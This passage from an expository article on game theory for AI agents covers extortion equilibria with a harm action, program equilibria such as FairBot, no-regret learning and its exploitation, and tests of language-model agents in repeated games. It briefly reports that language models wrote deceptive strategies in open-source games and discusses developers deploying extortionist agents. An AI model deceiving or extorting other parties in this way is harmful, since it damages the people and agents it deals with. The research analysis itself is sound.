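| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | −5, −1 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | −5, −1 |
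| Harm | −1, −5 | −1, −5 | −5, −5 |

Each agent's floor falls from 1 to −5, because all three of its actions pay −5 against an opponent that harms. This makes a new kind of equilibrium possible. The first agent always cooperates, the second always defects, and any departure leads to mutual harm for ever. The payoffs are 0 and 4. To verify that this is an equilibrium, check each agent's alternatives:

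1. The first agent gets 0 by complying. Its best departure is to defect, which pays 1 in that round and −5 in every later one. The average is (1 − δ) − 5δ, or 1 − 6δ, which is no more than 0 when δ is at least 1/6.
2. The second agent gets 4 in every round. No outcome in the table pays more, so it cannot gain by departing.
3. Once mutual harm has begun, an agent gets −5 whatever it does, so neither can gain by stopping alone.

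The first agent now gets 0, which was impossible in equilibrium without the harm action. Neither agent uses that action, so an observer would just see one agent cooperate and the other defect. A principal that ignored the harm action would calculate a floor of 1 and wrongly conclude that its agent was failing to best-respond.

Extortion in this game requires half the patience that cooperation required in the original game. But the threat of mutual harm can support a good outcome just as well. If both agents cooperate and any departure leads to mutual harm, the formula gives a minimum discount factor of (4 − 3)/(4 + 5) = 1/9.

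With the harm action, a known end date no longer protects agents from extortion. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, if both agents know which round is the last, the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round. Nobody can punish after the last round, so both defect in it. Defection in the round before therefore can't be punished either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With the harm action, two rounds are enough for extortion. In round one, the first agent cooperates and the second defects. In round two, both defect if the first agent cooperated and both harm if it did not. Without discounting, the first agent gets 0 + 1 = 1 by cooperating and 1 − 5 = −4 by refusing. This works because the one-round game now has two equilibria, mutual defection and mutual harm, and which one the agents play in round two can depend on what happened in round one.

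### Whether an agent would carry out the threat

A threat is less persuasive if carrying it out would hurt the agent that made it. Harming never gives an agent a higher payoff than defecting, and it gives a lower one unless the other agent also harms. Mutual harm is therefore an equilibrium of a single round only if each agent is certain that the other will harm, because with even slight doubt an agent would do better to defect.

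An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if its strategies would still be in equilibrium after any history of play, including histories that would never occur if the agents followed them. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that in two-player games, patient agents can reach any feasible payoffs above their minmax values in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In their construction, if either agent deviates, both punish for a limited number of rounds and then return to the original pattern of play.

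In the harm game, one round of punishment is enough. Suppose mutual harm lasts for one round after a refusal and is repeated if either agent fails to take part. By refusing, the first agent gains 1 now and loses 5 in the next round, so refusing brings no net gain if δ is at least 1/5. During the punishment, each agent gets −5 whatever it does, but failing to harm the other would bring another −5. Each therefore has a definite reason to take part that outweighs a slight doubt about the other.

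The victim's participation isn't necessary either. Suppose only the second agent can harm. If the first refuses to cooperate, the second harms it for one round and then the extortion resumes. If the second fails to carry out the threat, the first never gives in again and both defect forever. Harming gives the second agent −1 now and 4 in every later round, an average of −1 + 5δ. Letting the refusal pass gives it at most 4 now and 1 in every later round, an average of at most 4 − 3δ. The second agent does at least as well by harming if δ is at least 5/8.

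With three or more agents, requiring threats to be credible can raise the lowest equilibrium payoff. Suppose that three agents choose between two options and get 1 each if all three match, and 0 otherwise. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but they then get 0 too, and any later reward for them also goes to the third. At least two agents must choose the same option with probability at least 1/2 each, so the remaining agent can match both with probability at least 1/4 by choosing that option. If w is the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium and δ is the discount factor, this choice secures at least (1 − δ)/4 + δw. That cannot exceed w, so w is at least 1/4. Fudenberg and Maskin call such exceptions "quite degenerate" and rule them out by requiring that the agents' payoffs can vary independently enough to reward the punishers without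 also rewarding the agent they punished.

Other outcomes can be stable even when extortion is credible. In the harm game, it is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium for both agents to always defect, whatever has happened before, which gives each a payoff of 1. If the first agent is certain never to give in, the second gains nothing by harming it. Patient agents can also settle on mutual cooperation.

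### Fair division above the floor

With so many equilibria, a designer might select one that seems fair. Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, do this for two-agent games in which each round may involve a sequence of moves. They define an agent's advantage as its payoff minus its floor. Their algorithm looks for the outcome that maximizes the smaller of the two agents' advantages, then supports that outcome with threats. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma it selects mutual cooperation, where each agent has an advantage of 2.

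The result changes if only the second agent can harm the other. The first agent's floor is then −5, while the second's is still 1 because the first cannot harm it. Mutual cooperation gives them advantages of 8 and 2. If the first agent always cooperates and the second always defects, their advantages are 5 and 3. The smaller advantage is then 3 instead of 2, and no outcome gives the second agent more than 4, so the algorithm selects the payoffs 0 and 4. A rule that measures fairness from the floor therefore rewards an agent for its ability to do harm, even though it applies equally to both agents. A principal that agrees to such a rule should ask how each agent's floor came about.

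### Programs that read each other

Agents that can read each other's code can make their behaviour conditional on one another's without repeated encounters. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other programs before it selects a strategy for the original game. The submitted programs form a program equilibrium if no player can gain by submitting a different one.

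In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player that submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change.

The general construction works for any number of players. Each program contains a strategy for every player to follow and, for each player, strategies the others can use to hold that player to its minmax value. It compares the other programs' text with its own. If they all match, it plays its part, and if one differs, it plays its part in punishing that program's player. Tennenholtz concludes that programs can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player at least its minmax value. Here "feasible" has a narrower meaning than in the repeated game, because the programs randomise independently.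 In the earlier Battle of the Sexes, patient agents could average about 9 each by alternating between the two ways of matching, but two fixed programs with independent draws cannot do this in a single encounter.

In every program equilibrium, each principal still gets at least its maxmin payoff, because it could submit a program that ignores the others' code and plays its maxmin strategy using private random draws.

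But programs also make extortion possible in a single encounter. In the harm game, both players can submit a program under which the first cooperates, the second defects, and any difference in the code triggers harm. The first player gets 0 by submitting this program and −5 by submitting any other. The threat is credible because the second player's program carries it out automatically.

### Making program equilibria less fragile

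Exact matching fails if two developers write the same rule with different spacing. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe such equilibria as "extremely fragile" because a program would defect against a slightly different version of itself, perhaps from another community. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mismatch gives both players 1, which is their floor. In Chicken, the punishment for a mismatch is to go, so both programs would go and get 0, below their floor of 1.

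One repair replaces the comparison of text with a proof about behaviour. A program known as FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots seem to face an infinite regress, since each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the argument that resolves this regress, which relies on Löb's theorem, a result in logic. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can also prove P itself.

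Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. If P had a proof, FairBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The formal system can prove this conditional from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

FairBot can cooperate with a program whose text differs from its own. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot cooperates only when the other program does too, so a defector cannot exploit it. It gets 3 when both cooperate and at least 1 when it defects. FairBot therefore guarantees itself the maxmin payoff of 1 against any opponent, unlike many equilibrium strategies in ordinary games.

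No program can always determine whether a proof exists. Andrew Critch addressed this by limiting the length of the proofs that the program searches for, and showed that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since written the theory of these bounded programs in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This makes the theoretical results more trustworthy, but it may still be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, a practical obstacle that Cooper and colleagues raise.

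Another fix is for a program to simulate the other program instead of reasoning about it. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. He compares it to tit for tat, which starts a repeated game by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends once a simulated program cooperates immediately, which takes 1/ε steps on average. Each program earlier in the chain then copies that cooperation.

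To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose the opponent cooperates with probability c. The program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and with the payoffs above the opponent gets

1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c

The opponent's expected payoff increases with c as long as ε is below 2/3, so its best response is to cooperate fully. At ε = 0.1, an opponent that always defects gets 1.3 and one that always cooperates gets 3. The program itself gets 0.9 against a constant defector, slightly less than its floor, because it sometimes cooperates without checking.

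Programs can still cooperate when their developers choose different repairs. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proves that any two of four programs, the simulating program and three proof-based ones, cooperate with each other, provided the simulating program's ε is small enough when it faces PrudentBot. PrudentBot, a proof-based program designed to exploit unconditional cooperators, first checks that the other program would defect against a constant defector with at least a set probability. If ε is too large, the simulating program fails this check and PrudentBot defects. The copy-matching program does not cooperate with any of the four.

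Simulation is harder with more than two players, because a program that simulates two others may start two new simulations at every step and may never finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when each simulation stops. Their programs can then reach any feasible payoffs strictly above the players' minmax values. They also prove that, without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's construction can.

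Programs that read each other have had mixed results in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other's source code. Analysing that code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models can now write and interpret such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) that the models produced cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive strategies.

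### When agents can read only part of each other

Real agents seldom see each other's full code. In the model of Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives a belief, precise or vague, about which program it faces. The model reduces to ordinary program equilibrium with full information and to the original game with none. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency let equilibria sustain more cooperation.

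To see why in a simpler model, suppose a program always recognises a partner that follows the agreed rule, but detects a departure only with probability r. A player that submits a defecting program gets 1 if the other program detects it and 4 if not, an average of 4 − 3r. A player that cooperates gets 3, so cooperation is stable if r is at least 1/3. The discount factor in the repeated game has the same threshold because it, like r, is the weight on the punishment, with the remaining weight on the gain from defecting.

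The parallel extends to extortion. In the harm game, a victim that defects gets −5 if the other program detects the defection and 1 if it doesn't. Complying gives it 0, so extortion is stable if the probability of detection, r, is at least 1/6. The experiments of Duclaux and colleagues did not test extortion because their game has no harm action. Greater transparency makes more outcomes stable, and some of them are worse for one agent than the outcome without transparency.

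### When developers choose different equilibria

Developers usually choose an agent's strategy, or the training that produces it, before deployment. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* treats this choice as a game in which each developer selects an agent and receives the payoff that results from the agents' play. If the developers' choices are in equilibrium, the theorem guarantees each developer at least its floor in this larger game. But developers who work separately may choose agents that fit different equilibria, as in the earlier Chicken example.

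In the harm game, suppose the first developer deploys an agent that always defects, even when threatened. The second deploys an agent that demands cooperation and responds to refusal by harming the other agent forever. Each strategy is part of some equilibrium. When the agents meet, both defect once, and then the second harms the first in every round. The first gets −5 per round and the second gets −1, although both would have received 1 per round if they had kept defecting. Agents that can read each other might renegotiate before this happens, which is one way to raise the minimum payoff.

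Incompatible choices can do damage even when the agents have the same goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, by then an old language model. The researchers trained one to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and the other by moving left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers created the conflict deliberately, the experiment does not show how often it would arise by accident.

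Agents with different interests may also disagree about what is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two agents get nothing unless they choose the same option. The first option gives them payoffs of 4 and 1, and the second gives them 2 each. The first has the larger total, and the second is better for the worse-off agent. Choosing between the two with a shared coin toss gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximise the product of the agents' payoffs. Each of these three solutions follows a reasonable principle.

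If one developer trains its agent to maximise the total payoff and the other trains its agent to help the worse-off party, the agents choose different options and each get 0. Each could have guaranteed itself more, since their maxmin payoffs are 4/3 and 2/3. If neither agent adapts, this happens in every round.

Stastny and colleagues propose agents that can follow more than one principle and adjust to the one their partner follows. In their experiments, such agents cooperated significantly more often. However, an adaptable agent gives its partner a reason to be stubborn. In the matching game, the first agent gets 4 if it insists on the first option and the second agent adapts. The second agent gets 2 if it insists on the other option and the first adapts. If both insist, they get nothing. Developers choosing between stubborn and adaptable agents therefore face a game like Chicken.

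Different beliefs can cause conflict even if developers agree on what is fair. The post on multipolar deployment considers an agent that threatens another and may or may not have committed itself to carrying out the threat. Suppose the target loses 2 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out, and an uncommitted agent does nothing after a refusal. The target should give in only if it believes the probability of commitment is above 20%. Now suppose the threatening agent thinks the target puts this probability at 30%, so it commits itself and expects the target to give in. The target actually puts it at 10% and refuses. It loses 10, but would have lost only 2 by giving in if no further threats followed.

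If both agents had the same beliefs about the probability of commitment, and knew that they did, an agent would commit itself to a threat only when the target was going to give in. Nobody would carry out a threat, but agents would still extort concessions from their targets.

The post suggests that principals could build a single agent together, agree on a compatible set of agents, or at least agree on procedures for the most dangerous encounters. In the comments, one reader objected that the selection problem arises only when agents do not know whom they are dealing with. An agent that knows its partner's exact strategy can best-respond to it and get at least its maxmin payoff. But in the harm game, a patient agent's best response to an extortionist is to cooperate forever and get 0. So if a developer knows that its rivals' agents will always best-respond, it has a reason to deploy an extortionist.

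## What learning agents secure without reaching equilibrium

An agent that knows its partner's strategy can best-respond to it, but most agents have to learn how to play from experience and may never settle into an equilibrium. Even so, some learning algorithms bring an agent's average payoff close to its maxmin value over many rounds, whatever the other agents do.

### Regret and the maxmin value

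Suppose agents play the same game for T rounds and every round counts equally. An agent's regret R is the highest total payoff it could have earned by playing one fixed action every round against the others' actual moves, minus the total it did earn. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose regret per round, R/T, shrinks towards zero as T grows, no matter how the others behave.

A no-regret learner approaches its maxmin value vᵢ for much the same reason that an equilibrium pays at least that much:

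1. Against the moves the others actually made, the maxmin strategy would have had an expected total of at least T × vᵢ.
2. This expected total is an average of the totals that the fixed actions would have earned, so at least one fixed action would have earned T × vᵢ or more.
3. The learner earned R less than the best fixed action, so its average payoff is at least vᵢ − R/T.

The argument doesn't require the other agents to be stable, rational or independent of one another. R/T limits how far the learner's average payoff can fall below its maxmin payoff, as ε did in an approximate equilibrium, but here the learner's own algorithm keeps that limit small. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007) trace the idea back at least to James Hannan's work in 1957 in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*.

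### How Hedge works

Hedge is one of the simplest no-regret learners. It keeps a weight for each of its K actions and works as follows:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the round, work out what each action would have earned against the others' actual moves.
4. Multiply each action's weight by exp(η × that payoff), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate, and return to step 2.

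An action's weight is therefore exp(η × the total payoff it would have earned so far). This is the logit rule from quantal response equilibrium, with past totals in place of expected payoffs.

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Hedge's expected regret is at most

(ln K)/η + ηT/8

To see why, let W be the sum of the weights. In each round, ln W rises by at most η²/8 plus η times Hedge's expected payoff. It starts at ln K and ends at or above η times the best action's total payoff, because W includes that action's weight. Combining these and dividing by η gives the bound. A small η makes the first term large because Hedge reacts slowly, and a large η makes the second term large because Hedge reacts too strongly to recent rounds. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln K / T), where it equals √(T ln K / 2).

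With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the best η is about 0.024 and the bound is about 59, or 0.006 a round. Four times as many rounds would halve the bound per round. Adding actions raises the bound slowly. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, it is still only 0.019 a round.

In Chicken, payoffs range from 0 to 3, so the bound triples to 0.018 a round. Suppose a Hedge learner plays 10,000 rounds against an agent that always goes. The learner goes half the time at first, 31% of the time after 100 rounds, and 2% after 500. It loses about 89 in total to collisions, so it averages 0.991 a round, just below its maxmin payoff of 1. Against an agent that always yields, it learns just as quickly to go and averages 2.991, while its maxmin strategy would have earned 2.

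The bound applies to expected payoffs, so chance can still raise or lower the learner's actual payoff. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the learner's total over 10,000 rounds is at most 50, which is 0.005 for the average payoff per round. The bound also requires that opponents cannot predict the learner's random draws. In matching pennies, an opponent who could predict them would win every round.

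An agent can use Hedge only if it learns what its other actions would have earned. An agent that sees only the payoff of the action it took can use a related algorithm, EXP3. *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior* (2018) gives EXP3 a regret of order √(NT log N) for N actions over T rounds. EXP3 learns more slowly than Hedge when there are many actions, but its regret per round still shrinks to zero as T grows.

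*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) notes that when every agent is a no-regret learner, the overall frequencies of their joint actions approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. The payoff guarantee holds only on average over all the rounds, so a learner can do well early and badly later without violating it, and an opponent can exploit this.

### How others would have reacted

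Regret calculations hold the other agents' past moves fixed, even if different moves by the learner would have changed them. Powers and colleagues illustrate this with tit for tat, the copying strategy described earlier, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that always cooperates with tit for tat gets 3 a round, while one that always defects gets 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round.

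With these payoffs, defecting yields exactly 1 more than cooperating in each round, whatever the other agent does. A learner's regret is therefore the number of rounds in which it cooperated. Against tit for tat, the agent that always cooperates has the highest possible regret, yet it earns about three times as much as the agent that always defects, which has zero regret. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge cooperates at most about 235 times in expectation, so its average payoff against tit for tat is at most about 1.05.

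Policy regret, which *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior* also discusses, instead compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned if it had played differently and the others had reacted to that. But no learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Powers and colleagues imagine an agent that faces one of two opponents and doesn't know which. Both start by cooperating, but one defects forever once the agent defects, and the other defects forever once the agent cooperates. Whatever the agent does first, one of the two would respond by defecting forever. If the agent is facing that opponent, it can still secure its floor of 1 by defecting, but it has lost the chance of 3 or 4 a round.

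### Moves that change later payoffs

An agent with low regret may still get less than its maxmin payoff if its actions change its own later payoffs. Suppose an agent can run a machine carefully, which yields 0.5 a round, or at full speed, which yields 1 once but destroys the machine, so that every later action yields 0. The agent can guarantee an average of 0.5 by always running the machine carefully. If it destroys the machine in the first round, its average payoff over many rounds is close to zero, but its regret is zero because no other action would have yielded more given the machine's condition in each round.

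The agent can avoid this mistake if it knows how the machine works. Suppose instead that it must press one of two buttons each round, and that one gives a payoff of 0.5 while the other destroys the machine. If the agent doesn't know which is which, then however it chooses its first press, at least one arrangement of the buttons gives it a 50% or greater chance of destroying the machine. It therefore can't secure an average payoff much above 0.25, although an agent that knew the buttons could secure 0.5.

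Computation is another obstacle. If the game restarts after each encounter, a learner can run Hedge on whole policies, each of which specifies an action for every state of the game. With two actions in each of 100 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰. The regret bound over 10,000 encounters is only ten times larger than with a single state, 589 instead of 59, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of policies. But Hedge would have to update 10³⁰ weights after every encounter. A practical learner needs a faster method, which may not have the same guarantee.

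### How opponents can exploit a learner

An opponent can sometimes hold a no-regret learner to its maxmin payoff by repeating one action, as the agent that always goes does in Chicken. Deng and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. In these games, the opponent can average almost as much as it would get by committing to a strategy first and facing a follower that best-responds. It only has to repeat a strategy very close to the best commitment and wait for the learner to adapt.

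An optimizer that changes its behaviour over time can sometimes do better still. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller that offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it changes at random. The buyer uses a mean-based algorithm, which rarely picks an action whose total past payoff is far below the best action's. Hedge is mean-based. With the settings above, it has a less than 1% chance of picking an action whose total is 200 below the other's.

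In this example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 1/4 per round. Instead of setting a fixed price, the seller accepts bids of 0 or 1. If the buyer bids 0, it gets nothing and pays nothing. If it bids 1, it always gets the item, for free in the first half of the rounds and at a price of 1 in the second half. The buyer learns how to bid separately for each value.

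| Buyer's value | When it bids 1 | Its average gain at that value |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | In the first two thirds of the rounds | 0 |
| 1/2 | In every round | 0 |
| 1 | In every round | 1/2 |

When the buyer values the item at 1/2, it gains 1/2 in each free round and then loses 1/2 in each later one. It keeps bidding 1 because the cumulative payoff from that bid stays positive until the end. It finishes with 0 and has no regret, since always bidding 0 would have earned the same. The seller averages 1/3 per round, more than any fixed price would earn. By offering more bids and carefully timing the price of each, the seller can collect almost the item's full average value of 1/2, leaving the buyer with almost nothing at any value. The buyer's floor is 0, because it could always have bid 0. The same auction works for any distribution of values, so the seller doesn't need to know how much the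 buyer wants the item.

A buyer can protect itself with a better algorithm. When the item was worth 1/2, the buyer would have gained 1/6 on average by bidding as it did when the item was worth 1/4, which was to stop two thirds of the way through. Braverman and colleagues construct a no-regret algorithm that also avoids this kind of regret, and prove that the seller then earns no more than it would with the best fixed price. A buyer that only refuses to bid above its value is less protected. In the example, a seller facing such a buyer can still average 7/24 by lowering its minimum price over time.

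*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to several mean-based buyers whose values follow the same distribution. The seller can still collect the full expected value of the sale, even though the buyers compete.

### A stronger kind of regret

Deng and colleagues show that similar exploitation can happen outside auctions. The table gives their example, with 0.1 in place of a payoff they leave as a small variable. The optimizer chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

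| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The learner's maxmin payoff is 0, which it can secure by playing right. If the optimizer committed to one strategy as leader, it could get at most 0. Suppose it instead plays top for 5,000 rounds and then bottom for 5,000, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far.

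In the first half, the learner plays left and earns 500. In the second half, it keeps playing left for 500 rounds and loses the 500, then plays right for the last 4,500 rounds and earns nothing. It would earn 1 in each of these rounds by playing middle, but middle's total from the first half is so low that it doesn't catch up until the end. The learner averages 0, its floor, while the optimizer averages 0.9. If the learner had switched to middle halfway through, it would have averaged 0.55.

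The learner has no ordinary regret here, because no single action would have earned more than 0 over all 10,000 rounds. But it has swap regret, which is calculated separately for the rounds where it played each action. It would have earned 4,500 more by playing middle every time it played right. Some algorithms keep swap regret low, and Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer facing one can't average more than its payoff as a leader. The same limit applies to an optimizer facing any no-regret learner if the game is constant-sum or the learner has only two actions.

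Low swap regret therefore prevents this kind of manipulation, but in the game of Chicken, an optimizer that never yields can still hold the learner to about its maxmin payoff.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) extends the optimizer's guarantee to games in which the learner has private information, under mild conditions. With more than one learner, the optimizer may get less than it would as a leader whose followers play a Nash equilibrium, and *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners. The optimizer can still secure what it would get if the followers played a correlated equilibrium.

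In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) consider a learner that knows only how likely its opponent is to have each of several objectives. They assume the opponent will respond to the learner's algorithm in whatever way best serves its own objective, and they show how to efficiently construct the best no-regret algorithm for this learner. In effect, the algorithm offers each type of opponent a pattern of joint play and switches to low-swap-regret learning if the opponent departs from it. They also cite earlier work showing that standard no-regret algorithms are a poor choice in some games, because another algorithm does at least as well for the learner whatever the opponent's objective, and sometimes better.

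### Safety as one of several criteria

Powers and colleagues argue that a learning algorithm should aim for more than low regret. For two-player games, they propose three criteria, each of which allows a small error and some time for exploration:

- Targeted optimality: against any opponent in a chosen class, the agent earns as much as a best response to that opponent would.
- Auto-compatibility: when the algorithm plays a copy of itself, the outcome is Pareto-efficient, so no other outcome is better for one agent and worse for neither.
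- Safety: against any opponent at all, the agent earns at least its maxmin value.

A no-regret learner meets the safety criterion but can fail the other two. For example, if the chosen class of opponents includes tit for tat, targeted optimality requires the agent to cooperate, which a no-regret learner may not do.

Powers and colleagues combine the criteria in an algorithm that first works out what kind of opponents it faces. It plays one action for a set number of rounds and then another, a pattern that an opponent with a fixed mixed strategy is very unlikely to produce by chance. If the others play fixed strategies, it best-responds. If they are copies of itself, they coordinate on the joint play with the highest total payoff that gives each of them at least its floor. If it can tell that the others are neither, it plays its maxmin strategy.

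A rival can exploit a safe algorithm if it knows the algorithm will always secure its maxmin payoff. In Chicken, an agent must almost always yield to get at least 1 against an opponent that always goes. Always going is therefore the best reply to any safe algorithm, and it gets 3. Two safe algorithms can't both get 3 from each other, so at least one developer would gain by replacing its algorithm with one that always goes. An algorithm could deter this only by going too, but then it would get 0 and no longer be safe.

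Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2019), in *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*, also require safety, and measure failure by how far an agent's total falls below T × vᵢ. When two copies of their algorithm meet, they seek an outcome that gives both agents equal gains over their maxmin payoffs, close to the division that Munoz de Cote and Littman proposed. The agents must learn the payoffs from noisy samples, and their regret relative to this outcome grows roughly as T^(2/3). For 10,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is about 464, while √T is 100. Tossou and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better, because a tiny error in the estimated payoffs can change which outcome looks fair and greatly reduce one agent's payoff.

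### An early experimental comparison

Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, tested how often 11 learning algorithms secured the maxmin value in practice. They paired the algorithms in every combination on 600 two-player games with two to ten actions per player, for 72,600 matches. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, and they recorded the last 10,000. The table shows how often four of the algorithms averaged less than their maxmin value.

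| Algorithm | How it plays | Runs below the maxmin value |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Estimates each action's payoff and usually takes the best, without modelling the opponent | 1.8% |
| AWESOME | Tests whether the opponent is playing an equilibrium or a fixed strategy, and responds | 7.4% |
| Minimax-Q-IDR | Removes dominated actions, then plays as minimax-Q does | 27.7% |
| Minimax-Q | Estimates payoffs, then plays the maxmin strategy for those estimates | 28.9% |

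Minimax-Q, which is designed to secure the maxmin value, missed it far more often than Q-learning, which does not consider the opponent's incentives. Zawadzki and colleagues suggest that minimax-Q failed to learn the payoffs accurately, and a maxmin strategy calculated from wrong payoffs may not secure the true maxmin value. Minimax-Q did especially badly against copies of itself, where cautious play left many outcomes unexplored.

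An earlier algorithm by Powers and Shoham also fell short of its maxmin value in some runs, despite a proof that its payoff would approach or exceed that value. It got at least its maxmin value in 97.7% of runs against Q-learning, but in only 68.0% against fictitious play, which best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. If two copies of fictitious play each get 1 when their actions differ and 0 when they match, they can get 0 forever, because both respond to the same history and keep switching together. Each could secure an average of 1/2 by choosing at random.

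These percentages are only a rough guide. The count includes very small shortfalls, which chance can produce when an agent's expected payoff equals its floor. Zawadzki and colleagues ran each match once and mostly used published settings without tuning them. The study is almost two decades old, and its games are far simpler than the environments in which AI agents now operate.

### Haggling between learners

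*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a post on a research forum, proposes a learner that would often do better than its floor without a separate procedure for recognising copies of itself. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can leave part of the environment's behaviour open, and the agent plans for the worst case that the hypothesis allows. The agent starts with a finite set of hypotheses about how the others behave, and proceeds as follows:

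1. Discard every hypothesis that the others' moves have contradicted.
2. Among those that remain, find the ones that promise the highest payoff, and pick one at random according to their prior probabilities.
3. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis until the others contradict it, then return to step 1.

One hypothesis is simply that the other agents might do anything. It is always true, so no experience can rule it out and the agent always has at least one hypothesis left. The post proves that a sufficiently patient agent's payoff approaches at least the amount guaranteed under any true hypothesis in its set. The payoff therefore approaches at least the most the agent can guarantee whatever the others do. Because the policies are deterministic, that amount is the pure floor, which can be lower than the maxmin value.

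In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent starts with the hypothesis that the other will let itself be exploited, so both defect. When this fails, they try slightly less ambitious hypotheses, and their demands fall until both can be met at once. To coordinate, each uses a "password" hypothesis that the other will cooperate after it plays a certain sequence of moves. If both finish their passwords at the same time, each sees the cooperation it expected and has no reason to stop cooperating.

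The post conjectures that play between two such agents ends either in a nearly Pareto-efficient outcome or with one agent getting only its minimax payoff while the other best-responds. The second outcome could occur if one agent has far fewer ambitious hypotheses than the other and lowers its demands much faster. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome would be mutual defection, with a payoff of 1 for each.

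Nobody has proved the conjecture. The post supports it with an informal sketch for a simplified model in which no hypothesis involves chance. The model also assumes that an agent can always return to a hypothesis's starting point, so testing one hypothesis doesn't ruin the agent's chances under another. An opponent that never forgives a defection violates this assumption.

With more than two agents, even the conjectured result fails. Some agents can form a coalition and stop searching as soon as they can guarantee their own demands. In the post's example, Alice and Bob settle on a moderate payoff, although another outcome would have been better for Charlie without making Alice or Bob worse off.

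## How language-model agents have fared in games, bargaining and markets

A no-regret learner's average payoff is proven to approach or exceed its maxmin payoff. No such proof exists for language-model agents, which read a text description of a situation and reply with an action, so researchers have to test how they play. Most experiments report regret, joint payoffs or total welfare instead of comparing each agent's payoff with its maxmin payoff, and only some of those measures reveal a shortfall.

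### Regret in repeated games

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and three weaker models, all now old. In each round, each model received a record of what every action would have earned or cost in earlier rounds, then chose probabilities for its next action. The prompt didn't mention regret or explain how to use the history.

The models played six standard two-player games, 20 times each, and 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. In most games their regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and was often lower than that of two standard no-regret algorithms. Regret per round limits how far an agent's average payoff can fall below its maxmin payoff, so these models probably earned close to their maxmin payoffs or more.

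A finite experiment cannot show that regret per round shrinks to zero, so Park and colleagues fitted a curve in which total regret over T rounds grows as T^β. If β is below 1, regret per round is shrinking. In a 500-round test with random costs, β was 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.60 and 0.52 for the two algorithms. If those trends continued, GPT-4o would need about 100 times as many rounds to halve its regret per round, while the algorithms would need about six and four times as many. In this test GPT-4o worked from a summary of past costs instead of the full history, which seems to have made it play worse.

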